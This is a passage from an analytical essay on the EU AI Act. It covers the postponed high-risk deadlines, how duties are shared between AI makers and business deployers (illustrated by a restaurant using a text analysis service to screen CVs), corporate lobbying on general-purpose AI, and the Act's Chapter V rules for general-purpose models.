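The high-risk rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026.

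The postponement could last much longer for some systems. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor of credit-scoring software therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change the design as little as possible. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

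VDMA got its main request when machinery moved to Section B, so the manufacturer of the robot arm will deal mainly with machinery law. But by 2 August 2028 the Commission must add AI requirements to that law that reflect most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 17 on quality management. Manufacturers will have one main set of rules, but they may not have much less work to do.

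The legislators also narrowed the term "safety component" so that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This should exclude a good deal of factory software. A product's AI is also no longer high-risk merely because the product needs an outside check for radio interference, which removes one of the odder results of the test Bitkom had wanted to replace. Small and medium-sized providers may now use a simplified quality management system, previously an option only for the very smallest firms, so the legislators evidently took part of Mueller's concern seriously.

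Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. That is fair for credit scoring and remote biometric identification, which remain on the list. It is less fair for machinery, although much depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

Medical devices remain in Section A, despite objections from Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company. Two of its managers, Henkel and Schipmann, had complained that the term "safety component" was hard to interpret and that the EU's 2025 guidance on AI in medical devices mostly rephrased the law. The AI Omnibus offers device makers a more limited remedy. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit the matching duties under the AI Act.

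## Whether the maker or the business user should carry the obligations

Somebody has to do the work that comes with a high-risk label, and the 2021 proposal gave most of it to the provider. The provider of a high-risk system had to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- train and test the system on suitable data
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
- design the system to keep logs and to allow human oversight
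- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack
- run a quality management system
- carry out the conformity assessment, affix the CE mark and register Annex III systems in an EU database
- monitor the system after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities

Article 29 gave users far fewer obligations. They had to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep any logs they controlled and make sure their input data suited the system's purpose. If they saw a risk, they had to stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor. They also had to use the provider's information in any impact assessment that data protection law required.

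Most of the business user's tasks depended on the provider's instructions, so a user could follow poor instructions exactly and still do harm. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) argues that the draft's rules on explainability served both to help users operate a system correctly and to help verify compliance.

Under Article 28, a user took over the provider's duties if it put a high-risk system into service under its own name, changed the purpose of one already on the market, or substantially modified one. In the last two cases, the original company no longer counted as the provider.

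### One text analysis service, two uses

Microsoft illustrated the problem with a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. The restaurant first uses the service to find positive feedback in many customer reviews, and later to search CVs for keywords when shortlisting job applicants. Analysing the reviews raises no high-risk issue, but the employment section of Annex III covered software for screening or filtering job applications.

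Responsibility for the CV screening depended on the service's intended purpose, which the draft defined as the use the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the supplier had advertised the service for recruitment, the supplier was the provider of a high-risk system and the restaurant was only a user.

The draft was much less clear if the supplier had advertised the service only for reviews. Article 28 covered companies that changed the purpose of a system that was already high-risk, and this service was not. The restaurant hadn't developed the service, so it didn't fit the ordinary definition of a provider. A regulator might have argued that the restaurant had put a high-risk system into service under its own name, but the draft could easily have left the applicants with nobody clearly responsible for the provider's duties.

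Article 25 of the final Act closes this gap. A company becomes the provider of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

| The restaurant's use | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | No high-risk duties for either company | No high-risk duties for either company |
| CVs, with a service sold for recruitment | Supplier is the provider, restaurant is the user | Supplier is the provider, restaurant is the deployer |
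| CVs, with a service sold only for reviews | No clear provider | Restaurant becomes the provider |

This is harsh on a restaurant, which would need a quality management system and technical documentation for a model it has never seen. The supplier must give it information, technical access and other help, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn the service into a high-risk system. A restaurant that ignores such a warning takes on the provider's work without that help. A restaurant would do better to buy a product made for recruitment.

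Even then, the restaurant would have more to do than under the 2021 draft. None of the new duties applies yet, but deployers will have to assign oversight to competent people, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private firms, including lenders that score credit, will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system.

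### What the companies wanted to change

Google's submission asked for a definition of "deployer", separate from providers, distributors and importers. A business that modified an AI system, rather than the company that built it, would then be liable for the modification. This would not have settled who compensates an injured person, because the AI Act deals with regulatory duties and fines, and other laws cover compensation.

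The draft already included a "user" role and already moved responsibility to whoever substantially modified a high-risk system, so the request was less radical than it sounds. A new name alone would have changed little. The effect would have depended on how many duties came with it and whether the builder kept any.

Microsoft wanted a deployer to be responsible for implementing AI systems and accountability to rest with the companies closest to the people affected, especially for the uses in Annex III. It wrote that suppliers frequently have "no visibility" into how customers build AI services into their own systems. But it accepted that suppliers should test their systems, be transparent about them and adopt governance procedures.

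Microsoft also wanted to move a passage from Recital 60 into the body of the law. Under that passage, suppliers of software, data and pre-trained models were expected to cooperate with providers and users, but recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone by themselves. The final Act has a binding rule of this kind in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

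Microsoft also asked for requirements that specify outcomes and processes, because it found many of the draft's rules too prescriptive. Its summary gives no example, but an obvious candidate is Article 10, which required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large collection of CVs is free of errors. An outcome requirement might limit how far error rates differ between groups of applicants, while a process requirement might require the provider to look for errors and record how it handled them. The legislators kept Article 10 but softened it, so data must now be sufficiently representative and error-free "to the best extent possible".

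Microsoft wanted the duty to monitor a system after sale to fall on whoever is closest to its use, which in its example would be the restaurant. But the final Act still requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs. Deployers must also monitor the system and report problems, much as users had to under the draft.

Other business groups had similar complaints. CIPL (2021), a think tank on data policy, thought the definition of "provider" was so broad that it would put the same burdens on very different organisations. ZPP (2021), a Polish employers' association, published a joint letter that gave the example of an openly available deepfake detector. A newspaper could use it without any high-risk duties, but police use was on the high-risk list, and the developer might never learn of that use. The legislators later took deepfake detection off the list, but the problem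 remained for similar tools.

Press coverage of the submissions from Facebook, Huawei and Siemens mentions no requests on data quality, documentation or the division of roles. Tech Monitor reported that Huawei, like IBM, asked for a narrower definition of AI systems.

The developers of the most general systems had a more basic concern, because the draft assumed that every AI system has a specific purpose. Google argued that creators of general-purpose AI would find it difficult or impossible to comply. IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, suggested changes to account for systems that can carry out many tasks. The draft did not ban general-purpose systems, but OpenAI urged the Commission not to do so in future merely because some of their uses might be high-risk.

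### How much each side can know

The makers had a good point about some of the requirements, but "impossible" was too strong a word for the requirements as a whole. A supplier can't say how accurate its service is at shortlisting cooks if it doesn't know anyone uses it for that. It also can't pick training data that represents applicants it knows nothing about, or decide who in the restaurant should check the results. Even without this knowledge, it can document how it built the model, protect it against attack and make it keep logs.

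The restaurant knows what it uses the service for, but it can't see much of what the service does. Suppose the service shortlists 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of equally qualified women. With 20 applicants of each sex, it would pick ten men and eight women on average, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The restaurant would need nearly 400 applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. If it did find a bias, it could only stop using the service, because it could not retrain the model.

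The supplier could look for the same bias without any customer data by writing several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the results. It would have to think of CV screening first, but that use is not hard to foresee for a text analysis service. Microsoft's point about visibility is therefore much stronger for unusual uses than for common ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, agreed with Google that the draft dealt badly with multi-purpose systems. But it feared that powerful systems would escape scrutiny if regulators judged each one by a single stated purpose. Its submission, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (Brakel, 2021), called for a risk assessment of all intended uses "(and foreseeable misuses)".

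The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) turned this into draft articles. Makers of general-purpose AI would have to meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. An outside body would check their systems before sale. Both the original maker and a company that adapted the system could count as providers. The institute argued that one flaw in a widely used system could affect hundreds of applications, and mentioned the anti-Muslim bias researchers had found in one such system. It also cited a warning from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that small European firms would carry the whole burden if the law left the makers out.

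Mozilla (2022) similarly argued for sharing responsibility, and pointed out that the issue also arose with less famous systems than GPT-3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold many ordinary multi-purpose cloud services, such as object detection in images, often without specifying a purpose.

Sharing the obligations between the maker and the business user fits the facts better than giving them all to one side, but the institute's version had two weaknesses. An outside assessor who doesn't know how a system will be used can't measure its accuracy for that use any better than the maker can. The phrase "as far as possible" would also have been hard to enforce, because a maker and a regulator could disagree about which misuses were foreseeable.

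### General-purpose AI in the negotiations

The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI because "only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns obtained. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI. Under that article, offering a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act, and anyone who put it to a regulated use would become the provider. This was close to what Google and Microsoft had asked for.

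After France took over the chair in January 2022, it moved in the other direction, proposing that makers of general-purpose AI assess their own systems under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems. Minutes from 17 May 2022 show that the member states disagreed, and that some did not want the Act to cover general-purpose AI at all.

The companies objected to the French plan in public and in private. At a Google-sponsored POLITICO event in April 2022, Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, argued that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. In its paper of 11 July 2022, Google told the Commission that some requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice", much as it had argued a year earlier. That autumn Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that the Act did not need a specific section on general-purpose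 AI. The United States government sent the Czechs a paper with similar concerns.

In a white paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to The Verge Today, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It also described how it released products with strict restrictions at first and slowly expanded their features. A company that can do this has some control over how its customers use its models. The complaint about visibility is more convincing from a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download.

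The Council postponed the decision in December 2022. Its position applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, but left the Commission to work out the details. Makers could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.

The Council agreed this less than a week after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT's success made postponement harder to defend. The AI Now Institute and other researchers published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, with more than 50 signatories. In June 2023, Parliament voted for binding duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build.

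The negotiators then considered several tiers of obligations. In October, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against too many overlapping layers and asked the negotiators to reject a tier for "general purpose systems at scale". The final Act has no such tier, but the Commission can still consider how many business users a model has when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

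### The rules for general-purpose AI models

The final Act regulates general-purpose AI models, in Chapter V, as well as the systems that companies build with them. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, though many open-source models are exempt from these two requirements.

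Providers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties do not depend on a model having a single intended purpose, so they avoid much of Google's 2021 objection.

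However, they may not help the restaurant. If the supplier built its text analysis service on a large language model, it will receive information from the model's maker. But a small model that only sorts reviews into positive and negative falls outside Chapter V. The regulation think tank CERRE (2025) adds that the Act is written for a fairly linear chain from model to system to deployer, while many companies now combine several models and services in one product.

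The duties in Chapter V took effect on 2 August 2025, and makers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not these duties. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Google agreed in July 2025 to sign it but warned that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to sign and that Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

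Gstrein (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, expected the law's success to depend on effective enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V with fines only since 2 August 2026.

### Corporate Europe Observatory's claim of lobbying success

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, published its report on the AI Act in February 2023, before the final negotiations. On the group's website, Schyns wrote that "the lobby blitz generated the desired results" and linked to a petition. The full report says more cautiously that the lobbying "certainly appears" to have had the desired effect, and acknowledges that secrecy in the Council makes it difficult to establish how the lobbying worked.

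The group's politics are a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but the minutes, emails and company papers it obtained through freedom of information requests are still good evidence of what companies wanted and whom they met. Microsoft, for example, discussed the draft's impact on start-ups with a senior Commission official on 9 July 2021, while the public feedback period was still open. Facebook told the Commission that October that it was in touch with member states and members of Parliament.

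Schyns also counted 1,012 meetings about AI that members of Parliament had reported by January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of them.

| Organisation | Reported meetings |
|---|---|
| Google | 28 |
| BEUC (consumer federation) | 18 |
| Microsoft | 14 |
| Siemens | 12 |
| Meta | 10 |
| Huawei | 9 |

The table is incomplete because most members did not have to report their meetings, and their assistants never had to. It shows that Google had unusually good access, but not what Google gained from it.

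Some of the lobbying was harder to see. In September 2022, the software alliance BSA organised a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance said large technology companies had asked some small firms in his network to sign it, and his organisation had advised against signing. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the group said it forms its positions with its start-up members.

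This does not prove that lobbying caused the Council's delay. The member states were divided, and the text most favourable to the makers dates from November 2021, before most of the papers on general-purpose AI that the group obtained. The French plan of 2022 was stricter, even though the companies had been lobbying for a year. Schyns thought it "highly unlikely" that the final negotiations would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI, but ten months later the negotiators agreed on binding duties for its makers, including the chapter that Microsoft had said was unnecessary.
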